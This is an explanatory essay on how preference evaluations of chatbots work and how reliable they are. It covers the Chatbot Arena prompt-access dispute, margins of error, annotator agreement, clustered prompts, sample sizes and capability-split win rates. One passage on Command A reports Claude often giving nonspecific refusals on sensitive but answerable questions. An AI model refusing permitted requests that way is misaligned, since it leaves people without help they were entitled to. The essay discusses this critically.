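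Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA on unfamiliar kinds of request. They added 13 prompts to the seven without a related training example, and rated 45% of the 20 answers excellent and 20% failures. Among the original 50, half were excellent and 12% failed. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that LIMA relied on familiar formats. But the researchers did the rating themselves and rated only LIMA, so the results don't show whether a commercial system would have had a larger lead on the unfamiliar prompts.

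Zhou and colleagues point out that developers of the commercial systems may have trained them on millions of real users' prompts, so a test with more such prompts might have been harder for LIMA.

### Training on prompts from the Arena

A test that runs continuously on a public website lets developers train on its prompts. A developer that runs its own model can store every question the Arena sends to it. If visitors ask similar questions the following month, a model trained on the stored ones may answer them better.

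Arena users often ask similar things. Singh and colleagues, many of them at Cohere, a company with models on the Arena, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-duplicates.

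Some developers see more prompts than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers could not collect the prompts directly and could ask the Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that open models account for 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, and adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

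To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The versions differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena battles, with the rest coming from Cohere's own collection. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the Arena's operators had selected from its users' questions. GPT-4o judged the responses. They also ran MMLU to check general ability.

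| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The Arena-Hard result alone would suggest that the last version had caught up with Llama 3.1 8B, even though the training would seem to have achieved nothing if measured only by MMLU.

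LMArena replied that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes, and so doesn't support a claim of 112% gains on the Arena itself. LMArena is right about that figure. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and the Arena's rankings, but that correlation describes models trained in the usual ways, and it could weaken for a model trained on Arena data to raise its score. In later conference slides, Singh and colleagues label the gain as a result on Arena-Hard, but they still conclude that access to more data enables overfitting to the Arena, meaning gains there that don't carry over elsewhere.

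The experiment is good evidence that training on a source raises scores on prompts from that source, but weaker evidence that the improvement is limited to those prompts. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained became much better at following instructions with little or no gain on MMLU. The Arena data might likewise have made Cohere's model more helpful in general without affecting its MMLU score. Open-ended prompts from another source, such as a company's customer messages, would have been a better check. If the win rate had also risen by 26 points on those, the Arena data would have been good training data in general, with no special advantage on Arena prompts.

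Memorized prompts can't account for much of a gain that large. If 9% of next month's prompts are repeats, and training raises a model's win rate on them from 50% to 100%, its overall win rate rises by only 4.5 points. Most of the 26 points must have come from learning to answer the kinds of questions Arena users ask, in a way that GPT-4o rates highly. Removing duplicates from a test would leave that advantage in place.

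Developers can also use the Arena to choose among versions of a model before release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4, and object that a developer can publish the best score and withdraw the others. When they tested several versions of their own, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. LMArena says that any developer may test several versions, and estimates that picking the luckiest adds about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the win rate against an equal opponent by 1.6 percentage points. New votes correct for a lucky score, as LMArena points out, but they don't remove the advantage of having practiced on Arena prompts, because the new prompts come from the same public.

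### Combining several sources

Taking test prompts from several sources makes it harder for one model's training data to match them all. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) combined 805 prompts from five test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna. To check the combined set, they used language models as judges to compare 11 systems with the same reference model, both on these prompts and on 200 real requests that people had typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca. The win rates on the two sets were very closely related, with an r² of 0.97, where 1 would mean that one predicted the other perfectly.

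This is the best evidence here that the source of the prompts need not matter much. Dubois and colleagues found that combining the sets was important for matching the real requests. But the systems ranged from an untrained LLaMA model, which won 11% of its comparisons on the combined set, to GPT-4, which won 79%. Over a range that wide, an r² of 0.97 still leaves typical differences of about three points. With differences of that size, we can tell a weak model from a strong one, but we can't reliably rank two as close as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT. The real requests were also simple single messages, and Dubois and colleagues removed any that were unsafe or contained personal information.

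Meta controlled both sources of prompts, which were messages from its staff and conversations from annotators. The conversations made up 54% of the prompts, so if familiarity with annotators' conversations had raised Llama 2-Chat's score on them by just over three points, it would account for the model's entire 1.75-point margin above an even score. The model's win rates on the two sources were nearly equal, which is some evidence against such an effect. The effect is still possible, because Llama 2-Chat could have been worse at continuing conversations and made up the difference through familiarity.

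## What a few thousand prompts can and cannot settle

Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 1.75 points above even against ChatGPT on 4,173 prompts. Another 4,173 prompts of the same kinds would have given a slightly different score, and this chance variation is called sampling error. Unlike coverage error, it shrinks as an evaluator adds prompts. A confidence interval for a win rate normally measures only sampling error.

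### The margin of error

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently from a large pool, and a model would win a share p of the comparisons if the evaluator used the whole pool. The win rate on the n prompts will differ from p by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval. If many evaluators each drew their own prompts and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain p. Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators put the measured win rate into the formula instead. For Llama 2-Chat's 36%, the square root of p(1 − p) is 0.48, which gives these margins:

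| Independent prompts | Standard error | 95% margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.4 points | ±10.5 points | 25.5–46.5% |
| 300 | 2.8 points | ±5.4 points | 30.6–41.4% |
| 4,173 | 0.7 points | ±1.5 points | 34.5–37.5% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. The early comparisons used 80 to 300 prompts, which was enough to distinguish a strong chatbot from a weak one but too few to reliably rank two of similar strength.

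The 1.5 points fall within the 1% to 2% range that Touvron and colleagues report, if that range refers to the margin on each side. They give no formula, but the match suggests that they counted each prompt as one independent observation.

The score with ties halved has a slightly smaller margin of error, because a tie counts as 0.5, which is close to the average. The variance of a single result is 0.36 × 1² + 0.315 × 0.5² − 0.5175², or about 0.171. Dividing by 4,173, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 1.3 points. Llama 2-Chat's score is therefore 51.75% plus or minus about 1.3 points, or roughly 50.5% to 53.0%.

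That interval excludes 50%, so if the prompts were independent, chance in which prompts were selected is unlikely to explain the lead. But the margin is narrow, and a standard error 1.4 times as large would widen the interval enough to include 50%.

The interval also applies only to prompts like Meta's. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. Estimates of the second need wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The margins above include this added uncertainty.

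### Three ratings of one prompt

Three annotators rated each pair of answers, for a total of 12,519 ratings. The margin on the 36% should be based on the number of pairs, not ratings, because all three annotators saw the same prompt and the same two answers. If ChatGPT happened to write a dull dragon story, that could affect all three ratings. Using the number of ratings would wrongly shrink the margin from 1.5 points to 0.8.

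Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation. Let V be the variance in the expected result from prompt to prompt, S the average variance of a single rating around the expected result for its prompt, and K the number of ratings per prompt. Then

variance of the average = (V + S/K) / n.

More ratings per prompt reduce only the S/K part of the variance, while more prompts reduce all of it. Miller derives this for a model that answers the same question several times, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated ratings. In Miller's example, the chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which makes V equal to 1/12 and S equal to 1/6. Three ratings per prompt then cut the variance by 44% compared with one. Tripling the number of prompts, with one rating each, would cut it by 67%, which is also the most that unlimited ratings on the original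 prompts could achieve.

In an experiment with real ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, for the same annotation budget, rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of half as many.

Meta still had reasons to collect three ratings per prompt. New prompts cost money too, especially when an annotator has to hold a conversation with a chatbot, and with only one rating per prompt Meta could not have measured how often its annotators agreed. Two more ratings would have added little, since in Miller's example they narrow the margin by only 8%. This fits Meta's finding that using five annotators did not significantly change the results or the level of agreement.

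### Disagreement between annotators

Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, such as "better" versus "slightly better". A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the pair of models. It was near the bottom of that range for closely matched pairs, such as Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better.

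When two answers are about equally good, sensible people will choose differently, so low agreement on a close contest doesn't prove that the annotators were careless. The margin of 1.5 points already includes the noise from these choices, because that noise affects the one result that each prompt contributes.

The formula leaves out annotators' habits. Someone who likes long answers and rates 200 pairs brings that preference to all 200, so the results are not fully independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits made differences between systems look less significant and raised the number of raters needed from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

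Spreading the work over more people limits any one person's influence. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, did this in another comparison of Llama 2-Chat models with the same version of ChatGPT. They used 2,104 annotators to rate 13,372 samples. Each sample received at least three ratings, so each person gave about 19 on average. They also report that they combined the ratings by averaging them on the seven-point scale.

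Disagreement can also move a score toward 50%. Suppose careful judges would give a model 55%, but the annotators choose at random on 30% of the prompts. The measured score would be 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 50, or 53.5%. Adding prompts would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward 55%. If Meta's annotators sometimes guessed, a careful panel would probably have found a larger gap between the two models.

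### Related prompts

Prompts can be related too. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's corrected standard error adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

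where s_i and s_j are the results on the two prompts and s̄ is the average result. The extra term is positive when prompts in a cluster tend to come out the same way. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | questions on one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
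| MGSM | translations of one mathematics problem | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| DROP | questions on one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |

Clustering as strong as in MGSM would be more than enough to bring 50% inside Llama 2-Chat's interval. Meta's prompts were more varied than translations of one problem, but many were written by the same people. If every cluster has m prompts and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If 100 people each wrote about 42 of Meta's prompts, a correlation of just 0.025 between results on the same person's prompts would raise the standard error by a factor of 1.42, and the lead would no longer be statistically significant. Meta could have checked this by treating each writer's prompts as a cluster when calculating the standard error.

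Another remedy is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases. It repeatedly draws random sets of questions, keeping all paraphrases of each question together, and measures how much the result varies.

### How many prompts a difference requires

An evaluator can run the calculation in reverse before collecting any data. To detect a lead of size δ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are even, the number of independent prompts must be about

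n = 7.85 × variance / δ².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 the 80% chance of detection. With the variance of 0.171 from Meta's comparison, the formula gives these numbers:

| Score with ties halved | Lead over an even score | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | about 130 |
| 55% | 5 points | about 540 |
| 53% | 3 points | about 1,500 |
| 51.75% | 1.75 points | about 4,400 |
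| 51% | 1 point | about 13,400 |

Meta's set was therefore just about large enough to detect a lead of the size it found. A stricter standard would require more prompts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favor their own medical answers, reports that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% probability takes about 114 observations. By the same method, detecting a 55% win rate would take more than 1,000.

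In a similar example, where two models each receive a score on every question, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes between the models' scores, the variance is 1/12, and about 727 questions are enough. Miller's rule of thumb that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible.

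The correlation matters because two models often find the same questions hard. Subtracting their scores question by question removes this shared difficulty, so a paired comparison has a smaller error:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. A head-to-head win rate has this advantage already, since the judge compares two answers to the same prompt. Pairing helps again when an evaluator compares two win rates. If Meta's evaluations with and without a system prompt for ChatGPT both used all 4,173 prompts, the margin on the eight-point difference between them is 2.1 points for separate samples and 1.5 points with pairing and a correlation of 0.5.

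The choice of prompts also affects how many an evaluator needs. Lee points out that prompts that reveal quality differences produce wider preference margins and so require fewer judgments, while open-ended prompts tend to narrow the margins. An evaluator short of money could therefore choose prompts that separate the models. The result would be easier to distinguish from chance, but it could be less representative of the target use.

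A win rate for part of a prompt set is less certain than the win rate for the whole set. If Meta's five categories were equal in size, each would have about 835 prompts, and a win rate of 36% in one of them would have a margin of error of 3.3 points. Checking several categories also makes a misleading result more likely. Even if the true win rate were the same in all five, there would be a 23% chance that at least one 95% interval missed it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts for this by counting every comparison an evaluator runs, including any the evaluator may not want to report.

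### Different prompts for different opponents

Meta's chart shows Llama 2-Chat's results against several opponents side by side, but the prompt sets behind the bars differ.

| Opponent | Single-turn prompts | Multi-turn prompts | Total | Multi-turn share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,917 | 2,256 | 4,173 | 54% |
| PaLM | 1,869 | 2,143 | 4,012 | 53% |
| Falcon | 1,917 | 1,960 | 3,877 | 51% |
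| Vicuna | 1,917 | 1,390 | 3,307 | 42% |
| MPT | 1,917 | 1,293 | 3,210 | 40% |

For the open models, Meta limited the context to 1,000 tokens and removed any prompt longer than that. The limit for ChatGPT and PaLM was 2,000. The filter removed some conversations but no single-message prompts, and the MPT comparison ended up with 963 fewer conversations than the ChatGPT comparison. Touvron and colleagues don't explain why Falcon kept 667 more conversations than MPT under the same limit. Models divide text into tokens differently, which may account for some of that difference.

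The smaller totals hardly affect the margins of error. Llama 2-Chat 7B had a win rate of 60% against MPT's 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a margin of error of 1.7 points for 3,210 prompts. The missing conversations could matter more. If Llama 2-Chat's win rate on them were ten points higher or lower than on the rest, including them would have changed the 60% figure by 2.3 points.

The published results don't show which way the win rate would have moved. Long conversations might have exposed weaknesses in MPT, or in Llama 2-Chat's smallest model. Touvron and colleagues saw no trend with length in the ChatGPT comparison, but that comparison involved a different pair of models. Comparing Llama 2-Chat's lead over MPT with its lead over Falcon would require both win rates on the prompts that the two comparisons share.

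The length limit also means the results apply only to conversations short enough to pass the filter, no matter how many of those Meta had collected.

### More prompts of the same kinds

Adding prompts can make a confidence interval less trustworthy if something other than the prompts is also uncertain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes a test in which three AI judges assessed 4,676 Chatbot Arena battles, each using five wordings of the instructions. Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording, then checked how often they contained the average over all 15 combinations. With 100 battles, the intervals worked reasonably well. With 2,000, they contained the average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the verdicts of one judge with one set of instructions.

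Meta's interval likewise applies to one group of annotators, one question and one set of system prompts. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt, the win rate changed by eight points, more than five times the margin of error on the original rate.

Omitted tasks have the same effect. Messing notes that a toxicity test without coded hate speech will produce "precise and incomplete estimates". If coding makes up 20% of a reader's target use, and Llama 2-Chat would score 35% on coding prompts and 51.75% on the others, its true score for that reader would be 48.4%. The table shows what happens if Meta collects more prompts but still leaves out coding, and the measured score stays the same.

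| Prompts, none about code | 95% interval | True score for this reader |
|---|---|---|
| 4,173 | 50.5–53.0% | 48.4% |
| 8,346 | 50.9–52.6% | 48.4% |
| 41,730 | 51.4–52.1% | 48.4% |

Doubling the set narrows the interval by 29% but leaves the 3.35-point error untouched, along with the bounds for missing tasks.

A much smaller set with the right mix would serve this reader just as well. The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its squared standard error. For Meta's 4,173 prompts that is 3.35² + 0.64², which gives a typical error of 3.4 points, nearly all of it from the missing code. An unbiased set with the same tie rate would match that with about 150 independent prompts, 30 of them about code. This number depends on the assumption that Llama 2-Chat would score 35% on code. If it would score 45% instead, the bias shrinks to 1.35 points, and matching Meta's set would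 take about 770 prompts.

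## Prompt sets divided by capability

An evaluator with 7,000 prompts can report one win rate for all of them, or divide them into sets by capability, such as coding, reasoning or Spanish, and report a win rate for each set. Separate win rates show where a model is weak and which capabilities the evaluator didn't test. Readers can also weight the win rates by their own needs, without access to the individual votes.

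### Meta's evaluation of Llama 3

Meta's 2023 comparison with ChatGPT had no coding or reasoning prompts. A year later, Meta drew up a taxonomy for Llama 3 meant to cover as many capabilities as possible, and collected about 7,000 prompts to fit it. Six single-turn sets covered English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Three multi-turn sets covered English, reasoning and coding, in conversations of 2 to 11 turns. As before, annotators judged only the final reply.

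Meta spread the prompts in each category evenly over the subcategories and aimed for roughly 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. Every set went through quality checks, and Meta withheld the prompts from the teams that built the models so that nobody could accidentally tune a model to them.

Annotators used a seven-point scale again, but this time Meta published its rule for counting wins. An answer won only if the annotator rated it "better" or "much better". A rating of "slightly better" presumably counted as a tie, and the charts leave ties out. This rule keeps slight preferences from deciding the result, but it can discard most of the evidence. Suppose annotators find model A slightly better on 60% of prompts and clearly better on 3%, while they find model B clearly better on 5%. Model B would win by 5% to 3%, although annotators preferred A on 63% of prompts.

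Results for each set are less precise than a result for all 7,000 prompts together. If the nine sets were equal in size, and each model won a quarter of the comparisons and half were ties, the gap between wins and losses would have a margin of error of about five points in each set, compared with 1.7 points for all the prompts.

### Llama 3 405B against three commercial models

The table summarizes Meta's comparison of its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, with three commercial models. The entries on code execution and files come from a separate test of tool use with 2,000 prompts.

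| Opponent | Llama 3 405B ahead | About level | Opponent ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | Multi-turn reasoning and coding | Most other prompts | Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese |
| GPT-4o | Running code, drawing plots | English | Working with uploaded files |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | English, single-turn and multi-turn | Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese | Coding and reasoning |

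Meta describes Llama 3 405B as roughly on par with GPT-4 and its results against the other two models as mixed. It also reports that nearly all the differences from GPT-4 were within the margin of error, so some of the differences in the first row may be due to chance.

The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows most clearly how a single average can hide differences between capabilities. Suppose Llama 3 scored 55% on the two English sets, 45% on the four coding and reasoning sets and 50% on the three other languages. Its equally weighted average would be 48.9%, which would hide that Llama 3 was the better choice for English conversation and Claude for programming.

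A win on coding prompts may partly reflect the style of the answers, as with the factual questions in 2023. Meta found that tone, structure and length heavily influenced its annotators' judgments.

### What evaluators still choose

A model's win rate for a capability can depend on how broadly the category is defined. In Meta's test of tool use, Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4o at running code and drawing plots but lost when users uploaded files. A single win rate for tool use would have averaged these results and depended on the share of prompts that included a file. Meta reports only one result each for "reasoning" and "English", which could also combine wins on some kinds of prompts with losses on others.

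Meta's categories also mix skills with languages. Hindi has one single-turn set, with no separate results for coding or conversation. A programmer who writes to a chatbot in Hindi could combine the Hindi and coding win rates, but only by assuming that the model's strengths in the two add up. The human evaluation covered four of the eight languages that Llama 3 officially supported, so there are no win rates for French, German, Italian or Thai.

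The choice of difficulty matters in the same way. LMSYS found that Llama 3-70B won less often on harder prompts. Consider a hypothetical model that scores 56% on easy prompts, 50% on medium ones and 44% on hard ones. It would score 47% on Meta's mix, which has 60% hard prompts, but 53% for a reader whose requests are 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. Meta reports win rates by capability but not by difficulty, so readers can't adjust them to their own mix of requests.

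Meta spread the prompts evenly over subcategories, so the result for each category is also an average over Meta's taxonomy, which may be quite different from the mix of questions people ask.

### Preference tests in recent open-weight releases

Developers of open-weight models now publish long tables of results by capability, but most of the entries come from tests with checkable answers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with other models in 17 rows, and only two of those rows rely on a judge's preference between answers. Both come from Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's.

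Other developers build their own preference tests. *Command A* (2025), which describes Cohere's model for businesses, includes blind human comparisons on criteria that matter to companies and safety comparisons judged by a panel of language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with Google's and Anthropic's on writing and office work in Chinese. *QUEST* (2026) ranks two research agents, the new QUEST and the open-weight Tongyi DeepResearch, alongside agents from OpenAI and Google.

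| Release | Judge | Source of prompts | Tasks | Results by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Language model | Chatbot users | Hard prompts, creative writing | Yes, for both |
| *Command A*, safety test | Panel of language models | Cohere | Prompts that may elicit unsafe answers | For the rate of safe answers, but not for the win rate |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, writing | Not specified | DeepSeek | 6,007 Chinese writing prompts | Yes, with counts |
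| *DeepSeek-V4*, office work | People | DeepSeek | 30 Chinese professional tasks | By type of task |
| *QUEST* | People | DeepResearch Bench | 100 research reports | No |

DeepSeek's writing test has the most detailed breakdown, though its results don't apply to writing in English. On 3,170 everyday and professional writing requests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost 34.1%. It led in all six main categories, from official documents (54.8% to 42.2%) to everyday writing (69.5% to 25.9%). DeepSeek therefore stays ahead however the categories are weighted, but its advantage for a government office would be smaller than its overall lead.

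DeepSeek chose Gemini as the opponent because it was the best outside model for Chinese writing in DeepSeek's own tests. On a separate set of 196 prompts with complex instructions or several turns, the opponent was Claude Opus 4.5, which won by 52.0% to 45.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that Claude keeps an advantage on the most challenging prompts. But with ties halved, DeepSeek's score was 46.9%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so the two models could be equally good. Because the opponent changed along with the prompts, DeepSeek would have had to test Claude on the ordinary prompts or Gemini on the hard ones to find out whether difficulty explained the different results.

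The office test is smaller still, with 30 tasks. Human judges rated DeepSeek's work equal to or better than that of Claude Opus 4.6 on about 19 of them (63%), with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The tasks span 13 industries, so there are about two or three per industry.

*QUEST* summarizes its comparison by average rank, from 1 for the best of four reports to 4 for the worst. OpenAI's agent averaged 1.83, Google's 2.09, QUEST 2.29 and Tongyi 3.79. QUEST looks close to the commercial agents partly because it usually beat Tongyi. Its rank means that an average of 1.29 agents placed above it per task, and Tongyi, with an average rank of 3.79, can account for at most 0.21 of that. If there were no ties, the commercial agents beat QUEST on 54% to 65% of tasks, averaged across the two.

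*Command A* shows that judges may reward something other than the quality a prompt category is named for. In its safety comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a higher share of safe answers than Command A in all five published categories, which include self-harm, misinformation, and violence and hate. But Claude won only 26.4% of direct comparisons on the same kinds of prompt. When two answers were equally safe, the judges chose the higher-quality one, and Cohere says that Claude often gave nonspecific refusals where Command A engaged with the question. The win rate may be more useful to someone who wants helpful answers on sensitive topics, but the share of safe answers is a better guide for someone who mainly wants to avoid harmful ones.

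### Models that change places

Large score differences between categories don't necessarily change the ranking of the models. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tested six open and commercial models on 80 tasks set by students. The average scores of the best and worst models were 8.8 points apart, while those of the easiest and hardest categories were 26.3 points apart. The paper concludes that what a task tests matters more than which model attempts it. That is true of the scores, but the ranking changes from one category to another only if the models have different strengths.

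Arena-Hard is an example from early 2026. The benchmark's second version has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the developers use language models to pick challenging prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The first two columns of figures below come from Xiaomi's report. The last two combine them, first with equal weights and then by the number of prompts.

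| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Equal weights | Weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (open) | 54.1% | 86.2% | 70.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking (open) | 53.4% | 88.8% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 71.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 71.9% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.6% | 93.6% | 83.1% | 79.6% |

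Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat MiMo-V2-Flash by 9.2 points on hard prompts and lost to it by 9.5 points on creative writing. The margins of error are 6.1 and 6.8 points if the two models' scores are treated as separate samples, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. When the two prompt sets are weighted equally, the models are almost level, with MiMo-V2-Flash at 70.2% and Claude at 70.0%. Claude leads if hard prompts make up more than about 51% of the mix; otherwise MiMo-V2-Flash leads. The order of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude also differs between the two sets, but Kimi K2 leads Claude on both, so no mix of the two would put Claude ahead of it.

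If Xiaomi used the same judge for both sets, the change of prompts probably explains the reversal. Neither possible judge comes from Xiaomi or Anthropic, so a judge's bias toward its own developer's models wouldn't explain it. These win rates are against a reference model, and a direct comparison of MiMo-V2-Flash and Claude might have shown a smaller or larger gap.

Some reversals appear only in narrow categories. In DeepSeek's test of creative writing in Chinese, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at following instructions by 60.0% to 39.4%, but Gemini won 22 to 8 on the 30 prompts that asked for song lyrics. If DeepSeek's true win rate on lyrics were 60%, a result that poor would occur about once in 4,500 tries, and at least one of the 18 subcategories would show one about once in 250 tries. DeepSeek is therefore probably worse at lyrics than at other creative writing, although 30 prompts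 are too few to be sure that Gemini is better at them. In the separate verdicts on writing quality, DeepSeek won on lyrics by 16 to 14.

The order of DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6 on professional work also seems to vary between tests. DeepSeek did better on its own set of 30 Chinese tasks, but Claude led by 1619 to 1554 on GDPval-AA, a ranking based on the professional tasks in *GDPval*. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives DeepSeek an expected score of 41%. The two tests used different judges as well as different tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

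Merged scores are still useful for tracking the overall gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on that index, or about four months. But the delay may differ from one kind of request to another.

Newer models' ranks in Arena's public voting also vary with the type of task. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) reported that it ranked first on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Arena's standings, placed it in the top ten overall for the week of 13–19 July.

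*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) gives standings for 12–18 October in which an open-weight model trails a commercial one overall but beats it on code. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1497 overall and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 1488, each plus or minus five points. On code, Kimi K3 was tenth and Gemini 3.8 Flash was outside the top ten. The overall lead matters little in practice, since nine points give Gemini an expected score of 51.3%. The order on code may be partly chance, because scores around tenth place are very close.

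Kimi K3 also led Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max by 16 points on code while trailing it by 18 on front-end development. The people who vote on front-end development may differ from those who vote on other code, so the two results may reflect different judges as well as different prompts. By then, Kimi K3 had dropped to 14th on front-end development, three months after ranking first, as newer models joined the list.

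## Does a near-even win rate show that a model is as good as ChatGPT?

Meta's annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat 70B's answers to ChatGPT's about as often as the reverse. Anyone who concludes from this that the two systems were equally good relies on five premises:

1. Meta's prompts resembled the requests people make of a chatbot.
2. The tasks Meta left out would have produced similar results.
3. A model that writes a better next reply is also more useful over a whole conversation.
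4. Meta tested the two systems in the form in which people use them.
5. Two models that judges like equally are equally capable.

If one of these is false, the win rate alone can't show whether the model is as good as ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT was better.

### Prompts and missing tasks

Meta's staff and annotators wrote the prompts instead of drawing them at random from messages to a working chatbot, so the mix of requests may not be typical. The mix affects the win rate because ChatGPT was better at language assistance and Llama 2-Chat was better at factual questions.

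Touvron and colleagues also say that they had tested Llama 2 only in English before its release. Nearly 90% of the documents it learned from were in English, while German, the next most common language they identified, accounted for 0.17%. They warn that the model may not suit other languages, so a near-even win rate in English is weak evidence that it is as good as ChatGPT in German.

Including the missing coding and reasoning tasks would have made no difference only if Llama 2-Chat had also scored about 50% against ChatGPT on them. That is unlikely, because when Ivison and colleagues gave both models the same tests, ChatGPT led by 36 points on Python problems and by 17 on grade-school mathematics.

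### One reply and a whole conversation

The quality of a model's next reply may be a poor guide to a whole conversation, because models can differ greatly in how well they keep track of earlier messages. In an experiment by Touvron and colleagues, testers gave two versions of Llama 2-Chat a persona or a hobby in the first message and asked about it later. One version had been trained with Ghost Attention, a method that keeps a model following instructions from the start of a conversation. It answered correctly every time, up to the twentieth turn. The version without this training was right every time at the second turn, 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth.

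A judge who saw only the second turn would have thought the two versions equal. A later reply can reveal that a model has forgotten the first message, but only if the user's last message depends on it. The result reflects well on Llama 2-Chat, but Touvron and colleagues report no such test of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether Llama 2-Chat or ChatGPT remembered better.

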